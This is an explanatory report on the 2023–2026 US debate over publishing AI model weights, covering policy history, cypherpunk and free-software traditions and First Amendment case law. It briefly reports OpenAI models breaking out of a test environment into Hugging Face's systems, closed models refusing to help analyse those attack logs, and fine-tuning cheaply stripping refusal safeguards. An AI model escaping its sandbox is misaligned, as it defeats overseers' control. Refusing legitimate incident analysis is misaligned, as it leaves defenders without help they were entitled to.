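# Libertarian and Open-Source Ideas in the Debate over Releasing AI Model Weights

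## What releasing a model's weights means and what is disputed

A trained AI language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Others, including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, have published weights for anyone to download. Since 2023, developers, legislators and researchers have argued over whether companies should also publish the weights of the most capable models. They draw on older disputes about encryption, free software and regulation, and in Washington the debate has become hard to separate from rivalry with China.

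### What is in the file, and what a downloader can do with it

To produce text, a language model's software turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every word or fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights begin as random values. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust them slightly to make the model better at predicting its training text. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and teach the model to refuse some requests. The same file holds both the knowledge and the refusals, and anyone who has it needs only modest software to use it.

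Hardware can be a bigger obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which set off the dispute of summer 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory. Other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Anyone can download the large models, but running them requires buying or renting a server.

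Someone with a model's weights and the necessary hardware can run it without an account and without a company reading the prompts. This mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, but these refused, so its staff turned to open models they could run themselves, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

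Someone who downloads the weights can also record what happens inside the network as it answers, which customers of a closed service normally cannot do. But unlike a program's source code, weights contain no comments or readable logic, and researchers can explain only part of what the weights do.

The most contested ability is retraining. Anyone who downloads the weights can continue the model's training on new examples, called fine-tuning, to adapt it to legal drafting or a company's customer records. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse some requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing them from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

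### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model sees the requests that come in and can ban an account, change the model overnight or switch it off. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all customers worldwide. The Commerce Department had told the company that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use them, and Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

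No developer could have done that with published weights. A developer can take down its download page, but the copies already on other people's machines will keep working. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It also doesn't see what users ask unless they use a copy it hosts. Copies are difficult to trace because, as the House Homeland Security Committee observed, a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

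Both camps accept these facts but disagree about what follows from them. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open weights, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. To someone worried about misuse, the June shutdown is an example of a safeguard that developers permanently lose when they release weights. A customer who lost a working tool that day because of a government letter to someone else may well see the shutdown as a reason to want the weights on a private machine.

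### Closed, open-weight and open-source

| | What the public gets | What a user can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Access through the developer's service | Send requests and read answers, on the developer's terms | The weights, and the power to monitor, update and withdraw |
| Open-weight model | The weights and a licence, usually with software to run them | Run, inspect and retrain the model, within the licence | Often the training data and training code; no practical control over copies |
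| Open-source AI | The weights, the code, information about the training data, and the legal rights to use, study, change and share them | All of the above, and build a comparable model given enough computing power | Little except its staff's expertise and its name |

Public debate usually conflates the last two rows. In *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua treats open-weight models as open source in a broad sense, though it notes that their developers need not publish the training data, the full code or the training process. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, set a stricter standard in October 2024. Its definition of open-source AI requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is one of the few language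 models built to that kind of standard. Kimi K3, Meta's Llama models and most of the others in the news are open-weight only.

The French company Mistral publishes models under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. The blogger Voss objects that this covers only the weights, and not the training data, the training process, the computing power needed to rebuild the model or the evaluations that would show where it fails. Some licences are also more restrictive than the word "open" suggests. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, and the House investigators found new Chinese licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate with the developer.

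### Three policy questions and three traditions

The dispute over release is about who may publish weights, on what conditions, and who may then use them. A government could forbid publication, require testing for dangerous abilities before release, bar companies from using certain models, or merely decline to buy those models for its own agencies. Much of the American talk of a "ban" in 2026 concerned American companies' use of Chinese models rather than publication by American developers.

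Governments can also act earlier, on the computing power that training requires. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 the BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, extended its rules to chips that customers rent remotely. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies in countries including China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users. Some opponents of such controls want to write a "right to compute" into law, which would require government to justify any restriction on owning or using computing resources.

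If a criminal uses a retrained model to break into a hospital's records, liability for the harm might fall on the original developer, whoever removed the safeguards, the company that hosted the altered copy, or the criminal alone, who probably cannot pay. In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

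Three traditions in tech culture supply most of the arguments against restriction. Cyberlibertarians hold that computing and networks should be free of state control, that code is speech, and that encryption is a right. They believe people should likewise be free to write and read published weights without permission, although Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

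The open-source tradition comes from the free-software movement of the 1980s and the open-source movement that followed, whose members defend the freedom to study, change and share the programs they use. Its supporters want the same freedoms in AI, and the stricter ones complain that releasing weights without the training data does not provide those freedoms.

Market libertarians believe competition and property rights govern technology better than a requirement to get regulators' permission first. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) expect startups and researchers worldwide to build on open models because they are cheap to obtain and easy to modify.

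Supporters of limits on release do not share a single tradition. They include people who fear terrorism or cyberattack, people who fear losing control of AI systems, and officials whose main concern is China.

### From Llama to Kimi K3

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back. That July, the company released Llama 2 openly and allowed most commercial use.

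President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, asked the Commerce Department to study the release of model weights. In a July 2024 report, the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. The agency focused on marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond what closed models, earlier open models and other tools already make possible. In January 2025 the outgoing administration imposed an export control on the weights of the most powerful models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, as the forum post *The open weight paradox* records.

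By then the leading open models were no longer American. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. A week later Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have consistently come from Chinese labs. The US administration responded in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by promising a supportive environment for open models and leaving the decision to release them with developers. Axios reported that officials also privately drafted measures against Chinese models that year, including the liability order, but colleagues who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked all of the measures.

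Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models. The next day Xi Jinping, opening a conference in Shanghai, urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Within days the shelved American measures were under discussion again. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published their letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never sought a ban and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

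The White House then took the letter's position, at least for American models. In early August it showed companies a framework that it does not plan to publish. Developers may submit closed models for government testing before release, and the text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Xinhua, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that open models might still face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

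Policy on Chinese models remained a separate and unsettled matter. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found bans on government procurement but no blanket ban in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The Commerce Department also had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its Entity List over distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Being listed cuts a foreign organisation off from American business unless a licence is granted. The House report of 20 November cautioned American firms against using Chinese models, and its first recommendation was to build an American alternative.

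There is no sign of a general federal ban since then. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). So at the start of December 2026, an American company could publish its weights without a federal licence and could in most cases use Chinese ones. The year's heaviest federal intervention against particular models applied to two closed models.

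### Telling risk from ideology and interest

A position on these questions may come from an estimate of danger, a conviction about the state or property, or a financial interest. Financial interest is the easiest to spot. Axios suggested that how a company makes money helps to predict its view. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. But OpenAI and Google both signed the July letter, which counts against a simple commercial explanation, though only weakly, because signing took little effort and did not require either company to publish its best model. Three tests can do better than inferring motives from a list of signatories.

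Comparing people who share an ideology but differ on risk can help show which of the two shapes their positions on release. If two market libertarians disagree about release, and the one who expects serious harm wants limits, their estimates of risk probably explain the disagreement. If they agree despite very different estimates, ideology is the better explanation. Clear examples are hard to find. In July 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, attacked open weights on what look like market grounds, as a deterrent to investment and a road to "full AI communism". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that this misunderstands how markets create value. The exchange looks like a split within one tradition, but it is little evidence of how risk influences positions, because these two objections concerned investment and state control rather than danger, and Ball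 works for OpenAI.

Positions on open release should be able to shift in either direction as evidence about risk changes. In late July the British and American government testing institutes judged Kimi K3 to be well below other frontier models at cyber tasks, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September an American developer reported that a newer Chinese open model, from Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. Anyone whose view of open release rested on cyber risk had reason to worry a little less after the first finding and more after the second. Someone who never changes position may still be reasoning honestly if the new evidence is weak relative to their existing beliefs. When a company changes its position just as it acquires something to sell, the change does not show that it was responding to evidence.

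The arguments for open weights also have implications for compute and liability. Someone who defends open weights because the state should keep out of computing ought to oppose chip export controls too. A market libertarian who rejects advance permission normally relies on the courts to deal with harm afterwards, and so has trouble objecting to liability. Combining freedom to publish, chip controls against foreign rivals and immunity from lawsuits follows from none of the three traditions, but it would suit an American model developer very well. Still, inconsistency is not always a sign of self-interest. A person who cares only about risk might tolerate open weights, because no rule can recall them, but want strict controls on chips, because officials can count them and stop them at a border. The danger is unlikely to be equal in all three areas, so someone whose positions are perfectly consistent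 is more likely to be following a principle than calculating risk.

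## The cyberlibertarian case: weights as speech and private property

People who defend open weights as a matter of personal liberty mostly reuse arguments that programmers made about encryption thirty years ago. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in 1988 and read it in 1992 to the first meeting of the cypherpunks, a group of programmers around San Francisco who wanted everyone to have strong encryption. May predicted that people would soon talk and trade anonymously over networks, and that governments would lose much of their power to tax and regulate them. He expected officials to resist, citing national security, drug dealers and tax evaders. He admitted that many of their concerns would be valid, and he foresaw anonymous markets for assassinations. He still welcomed the technology and thought none of this would stop it.

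Eric Hughes, who helped found the group, was milder in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993). He wanted people to choose what they reveal about themselves, and he did not expect governments or companies to grant that out of kindness. Cypherpunks would write the software themselves and give it away. He argued that nobody could shut it down once it had spread widely enough, and that a law against it would apply only within a country's borders.

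John Perry Barlow, who co-founded the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in February 1996, on the day President Clinton signed a law against indecent material online. He told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Their laws of property and expression were based on matter, he wrote, and "there is no matter here". The Supreme Court struck down the law's main provisions the next year because they violated the First Amendment, which protects speech in the US Constitution. Cyberlibertarians have since relied much more on that amendment than on Barlow's claim that cyberspace was beyond the law.

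### Encryption goes to court

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a program that scrambles an email so that only its recipient can read it, in 1991. Copies soon reached other countries. American law then classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Federal authorities investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's entire source code as a book. Officials did not try to stop books at the border, and anyone abroad with a scanner could turn the pages back into a program.

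Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, brought the constitutional challenge. The State Department had refused him permission to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, both as an academic paper and as source code, which is the text programmers write. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. They gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another. As Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the ruling that made "code is speech" famous therefore has no legal force. By early 2000 the government had relaxed most of its encryption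 controls, after years of complaints from American software companies that they were losing foreign customers.

### The critics of the tradition

Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two British media theorists, attacked this way of thinking in *The Californian Ideology* (1995). They described it as a blend of hippie distrust of authority and yuppie faith in markets. They argued that the story of inventors escaping the state was false, because public money had paid for much of early computing and for the internet.

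Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, followed in 1997 with *Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community*. He complained that these writers treated the path of technology as inevitable and confused the freedom of individuals with the operations of "enormous, profit seeking business firms". David Golumbia's *Cyberlibertarianism*, published in 2024 after his death, is the harshest of the three. Golumbia argued that slogans about openness and digital freedom serve to keep democratic governments from regulating technology companies, even when people on the left repeat them.

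Defenders can answer that the internet's public origins give officials no right to license what people publish on it. They can also cite cases in which the tradition opposed big business. In 2000, when eight film studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine for posting a program that unlocked DVDs, the EFF backed the magazine. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 also showed government surveillance on a scale that the cypherpunks had warned of and others had dismissed.

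Golumbia's claim is hard to test because almost any limit on the state will benefit some company. Winner's is more useful because it raises the question of whose freedom is at stake. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) promises that open models will give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". Microsoft also rents out the servers that many of those Americans would need to run the models. The promise may still be true, but a company's freedom to sell computing differs from a citizen's freedom from surveillance, and an argument for one may not support the other.

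### The argument applied to weights

Cyberlibertarians argue roughly that publishing weights is expression, so the government may no more license it than it may license a book. Someone who holds a copy has a tool that companies cannot censor and officials cannot withdraw, which matters to cyberlibertarians because they see a greater danger in a society that depends for much of its thinking on a few firms, or on the state that controls them. They add that because copies spread beyond anyone's reach, a ban would take models only from people who obey the law.

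One can reject the claim about speech and accept the rest. The argument also supports a right to publish, not a duty. If the weights on a person's own machine are that person's property, the weights on Anthropic's servers are Anthropic's, and the company may keep them private. May would have had less respect for the company's claim. He hoped encryption would act as wire clippers on the barbed wire around intellectual property, and he would presumably have welcomed the leak of the first Llama model.

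### Are weights expressive in the way source code is?

The *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the Abundance Institute, a think tank, submitted to the Commerce Department argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over publishing and using open models. *AI IS SPEECH FULL STOP*, from the Substack newsletter aicounsel, makes the claim more strongly, arguing that developers select training data, add guardrails and refine the model with human feedback, much as a publisher shapes what it prints.

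Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, disagrees. A programmer can read a short piece of Python and see what it does, but even a skilled engineer looking at a model's weights sees only a list of numbers. People distribute weights so that computers can run them. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published in Lawfare, adds that no human writes the weights, so they don't express any particular person's message. The comparison with a publisher has some force against a law requiring models to be politically neutral, which would interfere with choices about what a model says, but much less against a rule that depends on whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon.

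Researchers exchange weights to study them, and this is probably the best reason to call weights expressive. Rozenshtein responds with an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it over and let someone take it apart, but that does not make padlocks speech. If conveying information about itself were enough to make an object speech, every object would be speech.

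The appeals courts have not agreed on how to treat code.

| Case | Code in dispute | What the judges held |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein (Ninth Circuit, 1999, withdrawn) | Encryption source code | Expressive as cryptographers use it; no opinion on object code |
| Junger (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Encryption source code | The First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas |
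| Corley (Second Circuit, 2001) | Source and object code that unlocks DVDs | Both can be speech between programmers, but Congress may restrict what the code does |
| Defense Distributed (Third Circuit, 2026) | Files for 3D-printing guns | The First Amendment covers code only where its use is expressive, and the challenger must show that |

The most recent of these decisions is the least favorable to open weights. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that a court must consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates, if anything. She did not decide whether the gun files were speech. The company had not explained what was in them and had declined an invitation to amend its complaint.

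A commercial release would do badly by those criteria because the numbers are unreadable, the file usually goes to a graphics chip, and its purpose is to run the model. A university group that publishes a small model alongside a paper, so that other researchers can examine the model, would have a much better case. *Securing the Weights*, by Trevino and Nikolich (2026), argues that weights should get no First Amendment protection at all. That seems too broad if protection depends on how the file is used, as it does in Krause's test.

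The Supreme Court may change the test. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked it to rule that the First Amendment covers communicative code without any further sign of expressiveness. In September the court ordered New Jersey to respond by 26 October. Such an order takes only one interested justice, as Edwards (2026) notes in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, and it does not mean the court will hear the appeal.

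Some libertarians prefer to base their argument on what models produce. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends chatbot output as speech that users have a right to receive. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote in June 2026 that lawyers should move beyond "code is speech" and find cases showing that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression (quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*). Rozenshtein partly agrees, accepting that the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is unreadable, and that users may have a similar right to use a model. But in 2024 he thought most users did not need the weights because they could use a hosted service. The shutdown of Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026 weakened that argument.

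### What the First Amendment would require of a licensing rule

If a court treated publishing weights as partly expressive, the Lawfare article expects it to apply intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that regulate what something does and restrict speech only as a side effect. The government must have an important aim unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not restrict speech more than that aim requires. The article was defending California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked certain catastrophic abilities or to take precautions that a public release would probably make impossible. The article argues that such a bill would pass the test unless officials rejected certifications without reading them or deliberately set standards that no model could meet.

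Paradis, in Lawfare in July 2024, would apply strict scrutiny to rules aimed at language models. The state would then have to show a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way to serve it. Preventing mass casualties is clearly a compelling interest, so the argument would be about whether a less restrictive measure, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would be enough. A general rule against publishing large models would probably be struck down, but one limited to models that had failed a specified test might survive.

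Procedure also matters, because a licensing requirement stops publication before anyone has broken a law. The judges in Bernstein objected that officials could refuse or delay a licence indefinitely without clear criteria. The Supreme Court had already required film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and face prompt court review. Courts demand less of permits that have nothing to do with content, but even these need definite standards and access to court review. Vagle wants First Amendment protections written into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. That seems sensible, since they would place little burden on a regulator with good evidence of danger.

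The June shutdown had little of this. *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that the administration's own order had rejected mandatory licensing for new models. It argues that this means nothing if officials can impose severe restrictions after release whenever they become alarmed. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Informal pressure followed by a directive gives a developer fewer protections than a published licensing rule would, so a libertarian who opposes every such rule on principle may end up with something worse.

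### A copy that nobody can withdraw

The claim about withdrawal is the soundest part of the case, because no letter to Moonshot could have disabled a copy of Kimi K3 on someone else's server. Censorship is more complicated, because open weights come with whatever their developer trained into them. DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects that Beijing censors, but in February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered questions about them. Access to the weights, which lets people remove safeguards, also let Perplexity remove propaganda.

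Running a large model independently costs more than the slogan suggests. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, guesses that turning a two-trillion-parameter model into a system as useful as Claude could take $100,000 a day in computing, plus expertise that few people have. Most people who have a copy of such a model will rent the machine it runs on, and the company that owns the machine can cut them off. The argument does hold for models that fit on a laptop.

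Jeffries makes a larger claim about gatekeepers in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*. He argues that trust in an institution is never permanent, because its staff retire, quit or get fired, and their replacements may be worse. His example is Equifax, the American credit bureau, which leaked the personal data of about half the country and still holds it. Ball makes a more political version of the point in the interview with Lambert. He says advanced AI will affect national security and Americans' ability to challenge those in power, so he expects officials to want control for good reasons and bad ones. He calls open weights the "insurance policy" and adds that foreign governments already fear that an American president could switch off public services that run on closed American models.

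This fear is reasonable, and the events of June made it more so, but open weights offer only partial protection. Copies already downloaded can't be withdrawn, but they fall further behind newer models each year. Hughes's cypherpunks could write their own encryption software in their spare time, but nobody can train a Kimi K3 that way, so users still depend on Moonshot, Meta or some other company to publish the next model. Ball concedes that relying on the goodness of such companies' hearts is "not scalable". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, also doubt that open weights will democratise AI as much as their advocates promise.

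Ball did not want open models to win outright even then. He told Lambert that a world in which AI models became a commodity would be "really bleak". In July, he objected that open weights deter investment and called them "inherently decelerationist", according to Truth on the Market. These positions are compatible, since he could want open models as insurance and still hope never to need them. But only his support for them as insurance gives much help to people who want developers to keep releasing capable open models.

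### Could a ban be enforced?

Hughes's point about dispersed software is correct but limited. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes take a little over six hours to download on a fast home connection of one gigabit per second. When an American court ordered the hacker magazine to take down its DVD program, people printed the code on T-shirts. An appeals court upheld the order in Corley. *The open weight paradox* compares controls on published models to guarding a factory "while the blueprints are posted online".

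The New Jersey case shows that a ban can still restrain an identifiable publisher with something to lose. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action, and the company took its files off the web. For the next few months it sold them by post on USB drives. Then the legislature made distribution to unlicensed residents a crime. The company is fighting that law in court but obeys it. It has published online again since 2020, screening visitors and refusing people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. The court record does not show how many of them got the files elsewhere.

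Frontier developers have far more to lose, and there are very few of them. A rule that applied before publication could keep an American company's weights private, which no rule could have done for PGP, because one person could write it and anyone could copy it. After publication, the government could act against websites that host the files, companies that build products on them, and cloud firms that rent out the chips. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Officials would need new legal authority for some of this, because the Biden-era export category for weights is gone, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes.

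A rule can also act as a ban without being called one. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) complains in its headline that the company merely wants to ban "everything that makes them good". That is an overstatement if a model can pass a safety test and still be published, but a test that no open model could pass would amount to a ban.

Foreign releases are the main weakness of an American ban on publishing weights. If Washington stopped American companies from publishing while China's Moonshot continued, Americans who obeyed the law would lose access to American open models, but anyone planning a cyberattack could still download a Chinese one. This supports the cypherpunk conclusion as long as Chinese open models are about as capable as those an American rule would withhold. It hardly applies to a model well ahead of every open rival, since keeping that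 model's weights private might allow months or years to patch software or prepare vaccines.

### How far the encryption precedent carries

Hughes called encryption "fundamentally a private act", and it mostly is, because it protects the person who uses it. It can hide a crime, as May admitted, but it does not commit one. A capable model answers questions and carries out tasks, including tasks aimed at other people, so releasing one can add to an attacker's abilities. The remedies also differ, since a back door in encryption weakens security for everyone who relies on it, whereas keeping one new model private leaves existing models unchanged.

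The precedent fits private use much better. Like PGP's users, a person who runs a model at home to discuss an illness or draft a political pamphlet wants nobody else to read what they write. A law could protect that privacy without giving every developer a right to publish every model. Supporters of a right to compute rely on a similar interest.

The history of encryption is also weaker evidence than it looks. Governments warned that strong encryption would help criminals, then relented, and society coped. That is a reason to discount official alarm, but it is one case, and governments would have faced the same commercial pressure to relent whether or not their warnings were justified.

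### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the cypherpunks' distrust of concentrated power but takes the danger from AI much more seriously than most of them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he cited a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 5–10% chance that AI would kill everyone. He proposed "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filtration, secure software and encryption. If defence is easy, people can be free to build without a central authority watching them. He was less confident that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, because he had learned from trying to keep Ethereum decentralised that such balances tend to be unstable.

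In January 2025 he wrote that if defence did not improve fast enough, he would prefer to start with liability rules. If something stronger proved necessary, he favoured a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that needed new signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for all machines or none, so no government could keep its own data centres running while it shut down its rivals'.

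Jeffries and Buterin both fear gatekeepers, but Jeffries dismisses any figure for the chance of extinction as made up and opposes nearly all restrictions on open models, while Buterin takes the figures seriously and would accept an emergency brake. This contrast suggests that estimates of risk affect which restrictions people in this tradition will accept. May is a partial counterexample, since he expected murder for hire and still wanted no limits, though the harms he had in mind fell well short of extinction.

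Buterin's brake would apply to data centres without restricting the right to publish, which makes it easier for a cyberlibertarian to accept. But it would do nothing about a dangerous model small enough to run on ordinary computers, and it would require the United States and China to let outsiders switch off their most valuable machines.

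## The open-source case: freedom to study, change and share

The cypherpunks gave software away so that no government could suppress it. Richard Stallman, then a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began campaigning for "free software" in 1983, about a decade before them, because he thought software companies were wronging their customers. Someone who bought a program without its source code could not see what it did, repair it or legally copy it for a neighbour. In 1984 Stallman launched GNU, a project to write a complete operating system that anyone could study, change and share.

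### The four freedoms and the split of 1998

The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines a program as free if its users may run it for any purpose (freedom 0), study and change it (freedom 1), pass on copies (freedom 2) and pass on their changed versions (freedom 3). Freedoms 1 and 3 require the source code, defined as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in". Users need not tell the developer what they are doing, and the developer cannot revoke their rights. "Free" refers to liberty, so anyone may sell copies. Many GNU programs carry a copyleft licence, which obliges anyone who redistributes the program to pass on the same freedoms.

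Some of Stallman's allies thought the moral argument discouraged companies. In February 1998, shortly after Netscape announced that it would publish its web browser's source code, a group met in Palo Alto to take advantage of the publicity. The Open Source Initiative's history (2006) says they wanted to appeal to businesses on practical grounds, under a label less philosophical and political than "free software". But Christine Peterson, who suggested "open source", writes in *How I coined the term 'open source'* that newcomers thought "free" referred to price, and that this, not the politics, was the problem.

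The terms "free software" and "open source" cover nearly the same programs. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman explains how their supporters differ by imagining a proprietary program that works very well. An open-source enthusiast asks for a copy, while a free-software activist refuses it and supports a free replacement. A closed AI model that outperforms every open one presents the same choice, and someone who values openness only as a way to make better software has little reason to refuse the model.

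Eric Raymond, a programmer who co-founded the Open Source Initiative, made the best-known argument for openness as a method in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997). He had watched Linus Torvalds develop the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, by releasing unfinished versions, sometimes more than one a day, and letting users find the faults. Raymond concluded, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He explains in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often* that each user puts different demands on the program and brings different skills. Users hardly need to coordinate with one another, only with whoever maintains the program, so adding helpers creates little extra work. Torvalds added that one person usually finds a problem and somebody else understands it, and that finding it is harder.

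Raymond's evidence was a single successful project, Linux, which had not collapsed under its own bugs even though so many people were altering it. Publishing code lets people check it but does not ensure that anyone competent will. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software used by a large share of the world's web servers, was in public code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

### Why the tradition is not simply libertarian

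Raymond, a libertarian, compared open-source projects to other "self-correcting systems of selfish agents", a phrase that could also describe a market. Stallman talks about social solidarity. His copyleft also depends on the state, because it uses copyright law to stop a company from taking a shared program and selling a proprietary version. No one could have enforced copyleft in Barlow's cyberspace, where property law did not apply.

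Others in the tradition want a public commons. In *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (O'Brien, 2026), the Open Source Initiative's director argues that every current AI system, open or closed, is built on shared code and research, and asks whether Washington will treat that commons as a strength or a threat. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, wants universities to build leading models in the open, since they can work on questions that will never earn revenue (*Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, Stanford HAI, 2026). The market may not pay for that work. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) cites a Mozilla report in which open models account for 20% of AI usage but only 4% of revenue.

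None of this creates a general duty to publish. In the GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, Stallman holds that someone who writes a program and keeps it private wrongs nobody, but that every copy they distribute should carry the four freedoms. By that standard, a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it private has done nothing wrong. Selling access to the model is different, because Stallman also objects to services that do people's computing on a server they cannot control.

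In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, went further on copyright grounds, urging Anthropic and other developers that train on large internet datasets to release their models, training settings and code to users under a free licence. It said that if it ever sued over its own copyrights, it would demand such freedom as a condition of settling (Open Access Tracking Project's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026)).

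China's government supports openness for reasons that have little to do with individual freedom. Xi Jinping's praise for open source in Shanghai in July 2026 was the first of his four points about AI. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". China's 2017 AI plan, written before large language models existed, already included the phrase "open source and openness", and Xi was calling security a precondition of development in 2014. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, the state is to give development and security equal emphasis.

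Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently considered the risk from Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases have put Chinese models into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also suit developers with too few chips to serve many users while training the next model. The government has less to fear from them at home than outsiders often suppose, because the weights already contain some political censorship and Chinese platforms check users' identities. Beijing can therefore encourage companies to publish weights for anyone in the world to use while it controls how Chinese services use them.

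### What the July 2026 letter takes from software

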